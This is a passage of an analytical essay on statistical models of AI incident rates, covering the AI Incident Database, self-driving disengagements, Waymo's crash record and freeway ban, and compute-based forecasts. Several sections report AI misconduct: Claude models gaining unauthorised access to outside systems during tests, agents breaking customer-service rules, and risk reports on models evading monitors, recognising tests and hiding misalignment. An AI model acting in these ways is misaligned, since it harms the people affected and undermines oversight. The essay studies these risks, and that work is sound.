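The power-law exponent is ln(382/149) / ln 2, or about 1.36, between the first two totals. It is ln(744/382) / ln 1.5, or about 1.64, between the second and third. The two values would be equal under a power law, apart from chance, so recorded incidents seem to have grown faster than any power law with this starting date.

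The evidence against a single exponent is modest. The best-fitting single exponent is about 1.52, which gives fitted counts of 140, 262 and 343. The chi-square statistic is 4.8 on 1 degree of freedom, and a misfit at least that large would occur by chance about 3 percent of the time. If clustering makes the variance twice the Poisson value, the statistic drops to 2.4 and is no longer significant.

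The choice of starting date matters more. If the clock starts in January 2022 instead, with the 98 incidents that the hackathon team counted for that year, the exponent between the end of 2024 and the end of 2025 is 1.95. If the clock starts in January 2024, the exponent for those same twelve months is 1.35, even though the incidents themselves are unchanged.

This happens because the counts look exponential, and exponential growth has no natural starting point. If annual counts grow by 56 percent a year, the exponent over the first two years is about 1.36 whatever the start date, and it then rises. Engineers can measure a new engine's age from when they first switch it on, but the AI Incident Database has no equivalent moment. January 2023 is just where Stanford's three comparable figures begin.

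The power law forecasts about 410 incidents for 2026 and 610 for 2030, while the log-linear model forecasts 564 and 3,325. The power law's 2026 forecast falls within the estimated year-end range of 355 to 430, but the power law fits the three earlier years worse than the log-linear model or the straight line does. That match is a poor reason to trust the power law's 2030 forecast, because late records are still to come. Measuring time from a year earlier would also have changed the 2030 forecast.

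### Why the database is not one system under repair

The power law describes one system, or a fleet of nearly identical ones, that is repaired and returned to service after each breakdown. In that setting, an exponent above 1 normally means that the machine is wearing out. That interpretation doesn't apply to the AI Incident Database, which covers systems as different as robotaxis, chatbots, face recognition and fake investment videos. A correction to Waymo's driving software does nothing to prevent investment scams.

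New products also add incidents from their own faults. Suppose each product causes ten incidents in its first year, about four in its second and about three in its third, which is a power law with β = 0.5. If companies launch 10, 20 and 40 products in three successive Januaries, the annual counts are 100, 241 and 515. The exponent for all the products combined is 1.8 between the first two cumulative totals and 2.3 between the next two, although every product is improving.

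Many of the recorded harms don't come from a fault in the usual sense. In a deepfake scam, the software that made the video may have worked as its developer intended. Hong and colleagues reviewed the 126 incidents in the database in 2021 and judged that only 72 could be related to reliability. They charted the industries and technologies involved in those 72 but did not estimate a failure rate from them.

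Pan and colleagues make the same distinction. They use incident narratives to classify causes but not to estimate rates, because the narratives don't include any measure of exposure. They think the standard reliability growth models would work for AI agents if companies logged each failure with the software version and the hours of work or number of tool calls that preceded it. No public dataset of this kind exists yet for AI agents, but the data from California's road tests of self-driving cars is an early example of what one could look like.

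### Disengagements per mile in California

Until December 2017, California published only monthly totals of disengagements (a test car's exits from self-driving mode). Since then, it has published the exact date of each one. *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (Hong, Min and colleagues, 2021) used the first two years of these dates, up to November 2019, for the four companies that had tested most.

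They modelled each car separately. A car's expected number of disengagements on a given day was its mileage that day, in thousands of miles, multiplied by a baseline rate. This rate was the same for the company's whole fleet and could change over time. They tried the Musa-Okumoto and Gompertz models for the baseline, as well as a Weibull curve, which is related to the Goel-Okumoto model but more flexible. They also fitted a spline, a smooth curve that can take almost any shape, to look for patterns the formulas missed.

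The best model for Zoox was a constant rate of about 0.6 disengagements per thousand miles. Cruise's fitted rate fell from about 0.2 to 0.05. Hong and colleagues describe Waymo's rate as falling from near 0.1 to around 0.05, but their published estimates imply that it first rose slightly, from about 0.08 to 0.09, over the first eight months. Pony AI's fitted rate fell from 10 to about 0.1.

The evidence for that hundredfold improvement is weak. In the first 200 days, all of Pony AI's disengagements came from two cars that drove about ten miles a day. A few bad days in those cars set the top of the curve, where the uncertainty band is very wide. None of the three formulas fit Pony AI's record well.

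Comparing the models does not help decide whether the number of faults is finite. Hong and colleagues scored each model with the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters; lower scores are better. For Waymo, the Gompertz model, which implies a finite number of faults, effectively tied with the Musa-Okumoto model, which does not (2,769.70 against 2,769.78). The spline scored about 13 points lower than either, so Waymo's rate probably changed in ways that neither formula allows.

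Hong and colleagues also checked whether some cars in a fleet failed more often per mile than others. Such differences could create a false trend, as they did with Proschan's air conditioners. They found no sign of them, with p-values of 0.84 and above, but the test may have had little chance of detecting them. Cruise's 304 cars had 154 disengagements in total, so at least 150 of the cars had none.

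Pan and colleagues returned to the same records in September 2026 with a simpler method. They totaled each company's disengagements by month and fitted a log-linear Poisson model with miles as the exposure, so the slope is the monthly change in disengagements per mile. They then measured overdispersion by dividing each company's chi-square total by its degrees of freedom, a ratio that is about 1 for a Poisson process. It was near 1.1 for Cruise and Zoox, 2.0 for Waymo and 3.0 for Pony AI. Multiplying each standard error by the square root of this ratio makes the uncertainty realistic.

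The ranges in the last column follow from those corrected standard errors.

| Company | Cars | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Monthly change per mile | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 123 | 224 | 0.083 | −2% | −5% to +1% |
| Cruise | 304 | 154 | 0.120 | −7% | −9% to −5% |
| Pony AI | 23 | 43 | 0.225 | −14% | −20% to −6% |
| Zoox | 32 | 58 | 0.593 | +1% | −4% to +5% |

A fall of 7 percent a month, sustained for two years, cuts disengagements per mile by about four fifths. Cruise's improvement therefore looks real under both methods. Pony AI's slope is also clearly negative, but it partly reflects the same early events from two cars.

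The two studies disagree about Waymo. The decline in its rate was close to significant with ordinary Poisson errors, but could easily be chance with the corrected errors. Pan and colleagues conclude that Waymo should have kept monitoring rather than "report progress". That is fair, but it doesn't mean Waymo had stopped improving. A steady fall of 2 percent a month would have cut its rate by more than a third over the period. Zoox drove fewer than 100,000 miles, and its uncertainty range is wide enough to include a fall of more than half.

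### Why a disengagement is not a crash

A disengagement depends on the test driver as well as the software. A nervous driver takes over early and often. If drivers come to trust the car, they will take over less, and the disengagement rate will fall even if the software hasn't changed. Pan and colleagues point out that the count also misses cases where the car does something dangerous and nobody intervenes.

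A company's rate also depends on the roads where it tests. Zoox tested in downtown San Francisco, where a mile contains more pedestrians, double-parked vans and awkward junctions than a suburban mile. Its rate was seven times Waymo's, and we can't tell from the records how much of the gap came from the streets. A company can also lower its rate by moving tests to easier roads, or raise it by moving to harder ones as the software improves. Hong and colleagues note that the data contain no information on speed or surroundings that could be used to correct for this.

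Researchers use disengagements anyway because crashes are too rare in test fleets of this size. Waymo's fitted rate at the end of 2019 was about 50 disengagements per million miles. Its driverless cars have since had fewer than one injury crash per million miles. The two rates come from different conditions, but with dozens of disengagements for each injury crash, researchers can detect a trend much sooner.

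However, the trend may track the wrong kind of event. Pan and colleagues advise against pooling the two kinds of event unless the analyst also models their severity. Of the four companies, Cruise had the most convincing decline in takeovers by trained test drivers, but four years later one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. One accident can't prove that the earlier improvement was false, but the decline in takeovers was little evidence of how a driverless car would behave after a collision.

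### Waymo's injury crashes per mile

Once a company removes the test driver, there are no more disengagements of this kind, so the record of driverless service consists of crashes. Waymo's online safety hub compares the company's driverless cars with human drivers. It counts any crash in which someone was reportedly hurt, inside or outside the Waymo car and regardless of fault. The crash data come from federally required reports, and Waymo supplies the mileage.

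*Waymo Spotlights Safety Record* describes an early comparison with human drivers, covering 22 million miles in Phoenix and San Francisco, in which Waymo's cars had 73 percent fewer injury crashes. By the end of 2025, Waymo had added Los Angeles and Austin and put the reduction at 82 percent. The Waymo release for March 2026 included Atlanta for the first time.

| Data through | Driverless miles | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
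|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 170.7 million | 0.71 | 3.90 | 82% |
| March 2026 | 220.6 million | 0.71 | 3.91 | 82% |
| June 2026 | 271.3 million | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

Waymo bases its human benchmark on police-reported crashes in the counties where it operates, leaving out freeways and giving more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It then adjusts the benchmark upward because people fail to report an estimated 32 percent of injury crashes to the police. The conclusion that Waymo's cars crash less does not depend on this adjustment. Without it, the June benchmark would be about 2.6 and the reduction 74 percent.

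The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, provides some outside support in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*. The institute applied its own standard for which crashes were serious enough to report to the police. It found 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles and concluded that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers.

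The table is badly suited to showing whether Waymo's cars are still getting safer, because each row includes all the miles in the rows above it and years of older driving dilute any recent change. Subtracting one release from the next isolates the newer miles. In the four cities that all three releases cover, the published rates imply 122 injury crashes through December 2025 and 176 through June 2026. The difference is 54 crashes in the latest 92 million miles, or 0.59 per million miles, compared with 0.71 before.

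The 18 percent drop could still be due to chance, since its 95 percent interval runs from a 40 percent fall to a 13 percent rise. The mix of cities makes Waymo's recent driving look slightly worse than it was, because a growing share of the miles came from Los Angeles, where its crash rate is highest. If each city had kept its earlier rate, the new miles would have produced about 69 crashes. The actual count was 22 percent lower, a difference that chance could also explain. A power law fitted to the four-city totals has an exponent of about 0.85, which would indicate modest reliability growth if it holds up.

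For serious injuries, the reduction appears to improve with each release, from 92 to 94 to 95 percent, but the percentages work out to the same three crashes in all three releases. Waymo had driven another 100 million miles without adding to them. At the earlier rate, about 1.8 more crashes would be expected, and the chance of none is 17 percent, so their absence is encouraging but weak evidence that the rate has changed. The count may also rise later, because Waymo waits for police reports before it classifies an injury as serious.

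Waymo acknowledges that it pools data from many versions of its software, and says that splitting the miles by version would leave too few crashes to compare. Pooling is reasonable for Waymo's stated purpose of measuring the difference from human drivers, but a reliability growth model needs the data separated by version, or at least by period. The reporting rules also changed partway through the data, when an amendment to the federal order took effect in June 2025. Waymo (2025) explains in its release notes how it handled the change. Companies must still report every crash with an alleged injury, so the amendment should affect the injury series less than the count of minor collisions.

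### Freeways and new faults

All of these crash rates are for surface streets. Waymo excludes freeways because it has too few freeway miles to analyse. Analysts also caution that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). A low crash rate under those conditions is good evidence about more driving of the same kind.

Waymo had meanwhile begun to carry passengers on freeways in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 on 5 November 2026. In another incident, on Highway 280 in San Francisco, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic.

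California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the department found "recurring incursions" by Waymo's vehicles "into active construction zones", which had continued despite corrective measures. Waymo replied that the events on Route 101 involved no injuries or collisions, and it also paused freeway rides in its other markets.

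Nobody was hurt and nothing collided, so a crash rate would have given no warning of this, even in a hub that covered freeways. The regulator acted on near misses, which, like disengagements, are more frequent than crashes and occur earlier.

The episode fits the idea that entering new conditions exposes new faults in a system. A closed freeway lane looks different from a closed city street, freeway traffic moves faster, and police rarely run rolling blocks on side roads. Waymo's engineers had few chances to find the faults that these situations expose during their years of repairs on city streets. The overall failure rate can then rise even if performance in every setting stays the same or improves. If a fleet has 0.6 failures per million miles on city streets and 2 in a new setting, moving a tenth of its miles there raises the combined rate to 0.74.

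Waymo's freeway incidents also show how much reliability growth models depend on the assumption that repairs work. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo had stopped freeway rides over safety for the second time in 2026. If the first fixes had removed the fault, the cars should not have kept driving into work zones. But the fixes may have helped, and the cars may have met many more work zones as freeway service grew. Distinguishing these explanations would require a count of the work zones the cars passed through correctly, which Waymo has not published.

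KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety': California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* reports that the restriction will stay in place until Waymo corrects the problems. When freeway service resumes, an analyst should count freeway miles separately, starting from the first one, and exclude the 271 million miles on city streets from the denominator of the freeway incident rate.

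## Incident types that rise or fall as models improve

Analysts can count incidents separately by cause, because the same improvement in a model can lower one rate and raise another. A more capable model may misread fewer documents but also write more convincing scam messages. A combined rate could hide the increase in scams, just as combining freeway and city miles can hide the more dangerous setting.

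### Adding up rates by cause

Actuaries call this a competing-risks model, because a person who dies of a heart attack can no longer die of cancer. The hazard rate of a one-off event is the sum of the hazard rates of its possible causes. For recurring incidents the intensities add up in the same way, provided each incident has exactly one cause:

λ(t) = λ₁(t) + λ₂(t) + …

Each term can then depend on capability in its own direction:

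λₖ(t) = Eₖ(t) × exp(aₖ + bₖC(t))

Here C(t) is the score of current models on a capability index, and Eₖ(t) is the exposure relevant to cause k, such as the number of tasks given to AI agents or the number of people scammers could target. The constant aₖ sets the general level of the rate. As models improve, the rate per unit of exposure falls if bₖ is negative and rises if it is positive.

Suppose a database records 160 incidents from AI errors and 10 from deliberate misuse in its first year. Incidents from errors then halve each year, while those from misuse double.

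| Year | Errors | Misuse | Total | Misuse as a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 160 | 10 | 170 | 6% |
| 2 | 80 | 20 | 100 | 20% |
| 3 | 40 | 40 | 80 | 50% |
| 4 | 20 | 80 | 100 | 80% |
| 5 | 10 | 160 | 170 | 94% |

The total has more than halved by year three. A log-linear model fitted to the first three totals estimates a decline of about 33 percent a year, and a chi-square goodness-of-fit test (1.6 on 1 degree of freedom) does not reject it. But the model forecasts 34 incidents for year five, a fifth of the true number. Fitting a separate curve for each cause would have forecast year five correctly.

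The growth factor of total incidents is the average of the growth factors of each incident type, weighted by each type's share of the total. Faster-growing types gain share, which raises the average, so if every type grows or shrinks at a constant rate, growth in the total can speed up but never slow down. The AI Incident Database's count by incident date seems to have grown more slowly in 2026 than in 2025. Unless late records and clustering explain that, the growth rate of at least one type must have fallen.

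For one-off events, removing a cause lowers the probability by a little less than that cause's share of it. If two causes each contribute a cumulative hazard of 0.5, the chance of the event is 63 percent, and each cause accounts for half of that. Removing one leaves a 39 percent chance rather than 32 percent, because the other can still produce the event in some cases where the removed cause would have acted first. This calculation assumes that the remaining hazard stays the same, but it may rise if, for example, scammers refused by one chatbot switch to another.

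### Shares of a growing total

The MIT AI Risk Repository uses a language model to label incidents in the AI Incident Database by type of risk. Based on these labels, the share of incidents that came from a lack of capability or robustness fell from 2021 to 2025. Over the same period, the share involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation rose every year, as did the share that someone caused on purpose. Systems that generate images, video or voices now account for about half of all reported incidents.

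The invented example shows this pattern, but a falling share doesn't mean that capability failures became rarer. If they fell from 30 percent of incidents in 2023 to 20 percent in 2025, their number would still have risen from about 45 to 72, because Stanford's total for all incidents rose from 149 to 362. The number would have fallen only if their share had dropped below about 12 percent. Failures per use could still have fallen if use grew faster than the number of failures.

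Shares do give information about relative growth. In the invented example, the ratio of misuse to errors quadruples each year, as it would if errors stayed constant and misuse grew fourfold, or if errors doubled and misuse grew eightfold. The MIT trends are therefore evidence that recorded fraud has grown faster than recorded capability failures. A general rise in press attention can't explain this because it would cancel out of the ratio. However, a change in how one type of incident is recorded, such as the addition of Balkan scams through Atherton's search, would affect the ratio. Similarly, if journalists lose interest in ordinary chatbot mistakes, that alone will lower the share of capability failures.

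The MIT team advises treating the trends as indicative, although they say the software's results match the experts' consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other.

It is also unclear how much of the growth in fraud is due to more capable models. Making a fake video of a celebrity depends more on having a cheap, convenient video tool than on having the best model available.

### The mix of incidents in RiskNet

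A much larger collection has a different mix of incidents. In *RiskNet*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) used software to gather 264,776 news reports of specific events and group them into 54,386 incidents. They labelled the incidents with categories based on MIT's. The largest category is lack of capability or robustness (19.8 percent), followed by cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm (18.2 percent), fraud and scams (11.8 percent), and false or misleading information (11.1 percent).

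RiskNet's figure for cyberattacks is surprising because very few of the recent incidents involving malicious actors were cyberattacks on an older page of the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*. Most were frauds, scams or targeted attacks. The two datasets use nearly the same category names, so the difference probably comes from their sources and labelling. About two thirds of RiskNet's reports come from one commercial collection of negative Chinese-language news about AI, and only about 1 percent come from the AI Incident Database.

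RiskNet's labels are also rough. In a test against human labels, the model that assigned them had an F1 score of 0.58 on the detailed categories, where 1 is perfect and both missed and false labels lower the score. The 93 percent accuracy that Zhang and colleagues also report is less informative, because most of the 25 categories plainly don't apply to any given incident and a model can score well by leaving them out. Even an error rate of 6.6 percent across 25 categories means about 1.6 wrong decisions per incident. The grouping software produced 476 groups from 351 known incidents in a test, so the total of 54,386 may be too high.

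RiskNet's published shares pool all the years, so they can't be used to test the MIT trends. In the invented example, pooling the five years gives 310 errors and 310 cases of misuse, an even split that hides a complete reversal over that period. It would be hard to make a yearly series from RiskNet because its largest source starts in October 2023 and changes the mix of languages and topics from then on. Still, nearly all the reports date from 2022 or later, which suggests that capability failures remained common after their share in the MIT data began to fall.

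### When a new version arrives

An index that rises steadily is a poor description of how users experience progress. A developer releases a version, repairs it for some months and then replaces it. The repair models for a single system can be restarted at each release:

r(v, u) = f + s × exp(−d × u)

This is the failure rate of version v when it has been in use for u months, for instance in failures per million tasks. The repairable part, s, shrinks at a speed d, and f is the part that no repair removes. All three can differ between versions. Customers often use several versions at once, so the total intensity is a sum over versions:

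λ(t) = Σ m(v, t) × r(v, t − T(v))

where m(v, t) is the number of tasks a month that people give to version v, in millions, and T(v) is its release date.

Suppose version A starts with 10 failures per million tasks, of which 8 are repairable, and repairs halve the repairable part every month. After six months, its rate is down to 2.1. Version B then replaces it, starting at 6 failures per million tasks, of which 5 are repairable. The rate nearly triples at the switch, although B is better than A was at the same age. An analyst who compares the average rate in A's last month with that in B's first will find that failures per task have doubled, while comparing the first month of each version gives a fall of 41 percent.

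In this example, more frequent releases would also raise the average failure rate. Over six months, version B averages 2.2 failures per million tasks. If the developer instead launched a new version with B's profile every month, users would always be using a version in its first month, when the average is 4.6. In practice, some repairs carry over, such as filters and training data that target known failures, so the increase should be smaller. But it could be larger if the new model has abilities that expose users to new kinds of failure.

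To fit this model, an analyst needs the version, date and cause of every failure, and the monthly use of every version. The analyst also needs the dates of updates, since developers can change an AI model or its filters without changing its name. The definition of a failure and the effort put into finding them must stay the same throughout. Otherwise, a more thorough search after a launch will look like a jump in the failure rate.

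The effect of capability then comes from comparing starting rates across versions:

ln r(v, 0) = α + βC(v) + ε(v)

Here ε(v) is a random term for everything else that makes one release better or worse. Each release supplies only one data point for β, however many failures it has, so even excellent records of a single developer's failures would leave β very uncertain for years.

Some developers have begun to publish incident counts along with the total number of cases searched. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts from testing, training and internal use for cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The search found four, or about 8 per billion transcripts, but in most of those transcripts the model had little opportunity to break into anything. An earlier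 search of about 141,000 transcripts, in which Claude might have had internet access during a cybersecurity test, had found three, or 21 per million, which is more than 2,500 times the rate in the larger search.

The four incidents were also not independent, since all of them occurred in tests that one outside partner had built. The models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. The earlier search missed the fourth incident, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. To compare versions, an analyst would need to know how many transcripts from each version had the same accidental access, and even then four incidents with a shared cause would be too few.

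### Whether agents become more reliable

Exposure is known in standard tests because researchers decide how many times each model attempts each task. OpenAI's self-harm tests, which the chatbot estimate relied on, compare successive versions this way for one kind of harm. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) makes a broader comparison of 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026.

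Each model attempted 165 general-assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench. The researchers ran every task five times under the same conditions. They also reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made some of the agent's tools fail. They asked each agent how confident it was in its work.

Over 24 months of model releases, agents' overall reliability improved only slightly, and much less than their accuracy. The reliability gains were moderate in customer service and almost absent on the GAIA benchmark. Agents that could solve a task often failed it on another attempt, and many still did worse when instructions were reworded. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Agents' stated confidence came closer to their actual success rate, but on GAIA it became no better at distinguishing correct answers from wrong ones.

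Rabanser and colleagues designed their measures to be independent of accuracy, so this does not imply a flat failure rate. Their score for consistent outcomes is the average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts at a task that succeed. An agent that always fails a task scores 1, the maximum. If its successor succeeds four times in five, the score drops to 0.36, even though failures have fallen by 80 percent.

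The overall score also leaves out how often an agent breaks a rule, for example by changing a booking without permission or refunding the wrong amount. This frequency is the measure closest to an incident rate. The researchers report these violations separately because an average would hide rare but severe ones. The newest models broke markedly fewer rules in the customer-service tests. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation, and severe violations were rare.

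The test is too small to measure rare failures, though. It has 26 tasks with five attempts each, and an agent that broke no rules in all 130 runs could still have a true violation rate as high as about 2 percent, or 20,000 violations in a million tasks. The study also used a language model to judge violations and tested only one agent setup on each benchmark.

Fewer errors per task may not mean less harm, because people supervise capable agents less. Rabanser and colleagues point out that coding assistants became popular despite their mistakes partly because a person checks the output before it takes effect. Suppose an agent fails at 10 percent of its tasks and a reviewer catches nine failures in ten, so that 1 percent of tasks cause harm. If its successor fails at only 5 percent and the company therefore removes the reviewer, harm per task rises fivefold. An analyst would then estimate a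 positive bₖ for errors from incident data but a negative one from benchmark tests.

### A low rate that rests on limited capability

Misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, could cause a catastrophe, but there are no past cases to count, so developers assess the risk by argument. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (October 2025) judged the risk from the company's models of that summer to be very low but not fully negligible. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) notes that Anthropic also applied this judgment to future models within a specified scope. That amounts to assuming that those models would bring no large jump in risk.

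Anthropic had raised its rating from "very low" to "low" by August 2026, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) on the blog ai.rud.is. The change doesn't give a growth rate, because neither label has a number attached.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its rating on several claims. It argues that the models are unlikely to be concealing strong abilities and that known misalignment would do little expected harm. Anthropic considers severe hidden misalignment across all situations very unlikely, citing experience with earlier models, experiments that trained models to be misaligned, the way it trained the current models, and its tests of them. The report says that safeguards such as monitoring, isolated computing environments and code review would probably prevent a catastrophe if a model were misaligned only in certain situations, but are only "somewhat likely" to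 do so if hidden misalignment extended across all situations.

METR's reviewers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), agreed with the rating in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They concluded that the risk was probably low mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They found Anthropic's evidence far too weak to rule out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. They also thought Anthropic's monitoring looked weaker in light of material withheld from the public version. The review was fairly brief and relied only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but made no redactions.

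The disagreement matters more for later models than for the ones under review. The risk from a model can be treated as the product of three probabilities: that it is dangerously misaligned, that it can then cause a catastrophe, and that safeguards fail to stop it. The two rows below use invented numbers and give the same risk today.

| What keeps the risk low | Misaligned | Capable | Safeguards fail | Risk today | Risk if "capable" rises to 50% |
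|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly limited capability | 20% | 0.1% | 50% | 0.01% | 5% |
| Mostly alignment | 0.2% | 10% | 50% | 0.01% | 0.05% |

More capable models multiply the risk by 500 in the upper row and by 5 in the lower one. If METR's reading is right, a developer in the upper row's position would need to make misalignment or failed safeguards 500 times rarer to keep the risk from rising. How far safety research could achieve this is a separate question. If Anthropic's evidence about alignment is as good as the company believes, the risk still rises with capability, but much more slowly.

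The three chances are also unlikely to stay independent. A more capable model may be better at evading monitors, making safeguards more likely to fail. It may also recognise tests more often and behave well in them, which would make misalignment harder to estimate. Anthropic lists undetected awareness of tests among the limitations of its analysis, along with the possibility that capabilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale". In the release-by-release model, a sudden change would appear as a jump in the hazard rate at launch, with no warning in the previous version's data.

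An argument from limited capability also requires good measurements of capability. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities relevant to automating AI research are growing fast and getting harder to measure. Anthropic's best task-based tests of these abilities have saturated, meaning models score too close to the maximum to be told apart. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on much more non-public data than the October review. In it, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

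## Forecasts keyed to training compute

Training compute, unlike a benchmark score, has no maximum. It is also by far the most common basis for thresholds in AI policy, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). To connect it with incidents, an analyst can replace calendar time in the log-linear model with the training compute of the leading models, C:

λ = kC^η

The constant k sets the level of the incident rate, and η is the elasticity. A forecast from this model depends on how much computing power developers will use. If training runs stop growing, the forecast levels off, whereas a trend in calendar time keeps rising.

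### Estimating the elasticity

If compute grows by a factor of g each year, its logarithm rises by ln g, and the logarithm of the incident rate rises by η × ln g. In the log-linear fit to Stanford's three annual counts, the logarithm of the incident rate rises by 0.443 a year, which is annual growth of 56 percent in the rate. The elasticity η is therefore 0.443 / ln g.

The research group Epoch AI keeps widely used records of training compute. Its *Trends in AI*, as updated on 5 November 2026, estimates that compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. That gives an elasticity of 0.443 / 1.609, or about 0.28. An older estimate of 4.5-fold growth gives 0.29. Epoch AI's 90 percent range of four- to sixfold growth gives elasticities between 0.25 and 0.32, and statistical uncertainty in the incident counts widens that range by a similar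 amount.

With an elasticity of 0.28, doubling the compute is associated with about 21 percent more incidents, and a tenfold increase with 89 percent more. If compute grows fivefold each year, it increases 125-fold in three years, which would nearly quadruple the number of incidents.

The elasticity also depends on how editors count incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists as an unsolved question how to count harm that one model causes across many people or deployments. If editors put more harm into each record as models reach more people, recorded incidents will rise more slowly with compute than harm does.

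### Why past data cannot separate compute from time

Incidents could also rise for reasons that have nothing to do with compute, such as closer press coverage. An analyst could try to allow for these by including both time and compute:

ln λ = a + bt + η ln C

However, ln C has risen nearly linearly with time, by about 1.61 a year, so the data determine only the combined yearly increase, b + 1.61η = 0.443. A high η with a low b fits the past as well as a low η with a high b. This problem is called collinearity, and recording more incidents per year does not solve it.

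The forecasts differ only when compute leaves its trend. Every row in this table fits the counts for 2023 to 2025 equally well, but the rows give very different numbers of incidents for 2028. In the slower-growth column, the logarithm of compute rises half as fast after 2025, so compute grows about 2.2-fold a year.

| Elasticity | Yearly change from everything else | 2028, fivefold growth continues | 2028, slower growth | 2028, no growth |
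|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (time alone) | +56% | 1,370 | 1,370 | 1,370 |
| 0.14 | +25% | 1,370 | 980 | 700 |
| 0.28 (compute alone) | 0% | 1,370 | 700 | 360 |
| 0.5 | −30% | 1,370 | 410 | 120 |

If the elasticity is 0.5, growth in compute strongly raises recorded incidents, while something else, such as better safeguards or fading press interest, cuts them by 30 percent a year. The annual counts can't rule this out. If it is true and compute stops growing, recorded incidents will fall by two thirds.

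The table holds compute at its 2025 average. Compute grew during that year, so if it had stopped growing on 31 December, the compute-only forecast for 2028 would be about 450 rather than 360. If growth had instead slowed from that date, the forecast would be about 780 rather than 700.

Even after a slowdown in compute growth, it would take years of counts to tell which model is right. If the growth of log compute halved, the compute-only forecast would be 20 percent below the time trend after one year and 36 percent below after two. Clustering can easily move an annual count by 15 percent. The time trend's forecast for 2028 is 1,370, with a 95 percent range of about 965–1,950 due to uncertainty in the fitted trend. If clustering makes the variance four times the Poisson value, the range widens to 680–2,760, which includes the compute model's forecast of 700 under slower growth.

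Small departures from the compute trend help even less. Suppose compute in a typical year is about a third above or a quarter below its trend, and incident counts have 15 percent noise. Estimating the elasticity with a standard error of 0.14, half its apparent value, would then take about 13 years of data.

Time and compute are also equivalent only along the smoothed trend. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) took Google's Gemini Ultra, at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, as the largest model of 2023 and OpenAI's GPT-4o, at 3.8 × 10²⁵, as the largest of 2024. The largest known training run in Epoch AI's overview is xAI's Grok 4, from 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶. The yearly maximum fell by a quarter and then rose thirteenfold, while incidents grew steadily. A compute model fitted to these three values fits the incident counts poorly (chi-square of about 25 on 1 degree of freedom), giving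 200, 187 and 356 incidents, compared with recorded counts of 149, 233 and 362.

This is evidence against using each year's largest model as the predictor, but weaker evidence against using compute in general. People in 2024 were still using models from earlier years, and many incidents involved smaller models. The compute figures are also estimates, because many developers do not publish them. A smoothed compute trend is therefore more sensible, even though it can't be distinguished from a time trend.

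### What could slow compute growth

Developers have increased training compute partly by lengthening training runs. Epoch AI estimates that the training time of leading language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It argues that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, a limit that developers would reach around 2027 on current trends. If runs stopped getting longer, compute growth would drop from fivefold to about 3.6-fold a year, unless developers added chips faster. In the compute-only model, incidents would then grow by 42 percent a year instead of 56 percent.

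Chip supply could slow growth further. Epoch AI notes that the top AI companies have expanded their computing power faster than the world's total AI computing power has grown by taking a larger share of it. They can't do this indefinitely, so their growth would eventually depend on chip production. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year. If training compute grew at that rate, incidents in the compute-only model would grow by about 29 percent a year. The slower growth shown in the table is therefore realistic, although it may not start until later.

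A complete stop is less likely. Even in the conservative scenario in Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), developers finish the hardware clusters already under construction before investment levels off.

### Does more compute cause more incidents?

The causal argument for the compute model is that larger training runs produce more capable models, which then cause or enable more harm. It applies poorly to the roughly half of recorded incidents that MIT attributes to image, voice and video generators, because Epoch AI's fivefold trend describes language models. Different kinds of models need vastly different amounts of compute, as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* points out, so the size of the largest language model may be a poor guide to the cost or quality of a voice-cloning tool.

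By the MIT AI Risk Repository's labels, misuse has also grown faster than other types of incident. In the hackathon team's counts, incidents involving malicious actors rose from 39 in 2023 to 83 in 2024, while all others rose from 110 to 132. With fivefold growth in compute, these counts imply an elasticity of 0.47 for malicious use and 0.11 for everything else. The second estimate has a standard error of about 0.08, so the true value could easily be zero. Both estimates rest on a single year's change, but they suggest that the overall elasticity comes mainly from misuse, often with tools that needed far less compute than the leading language models.

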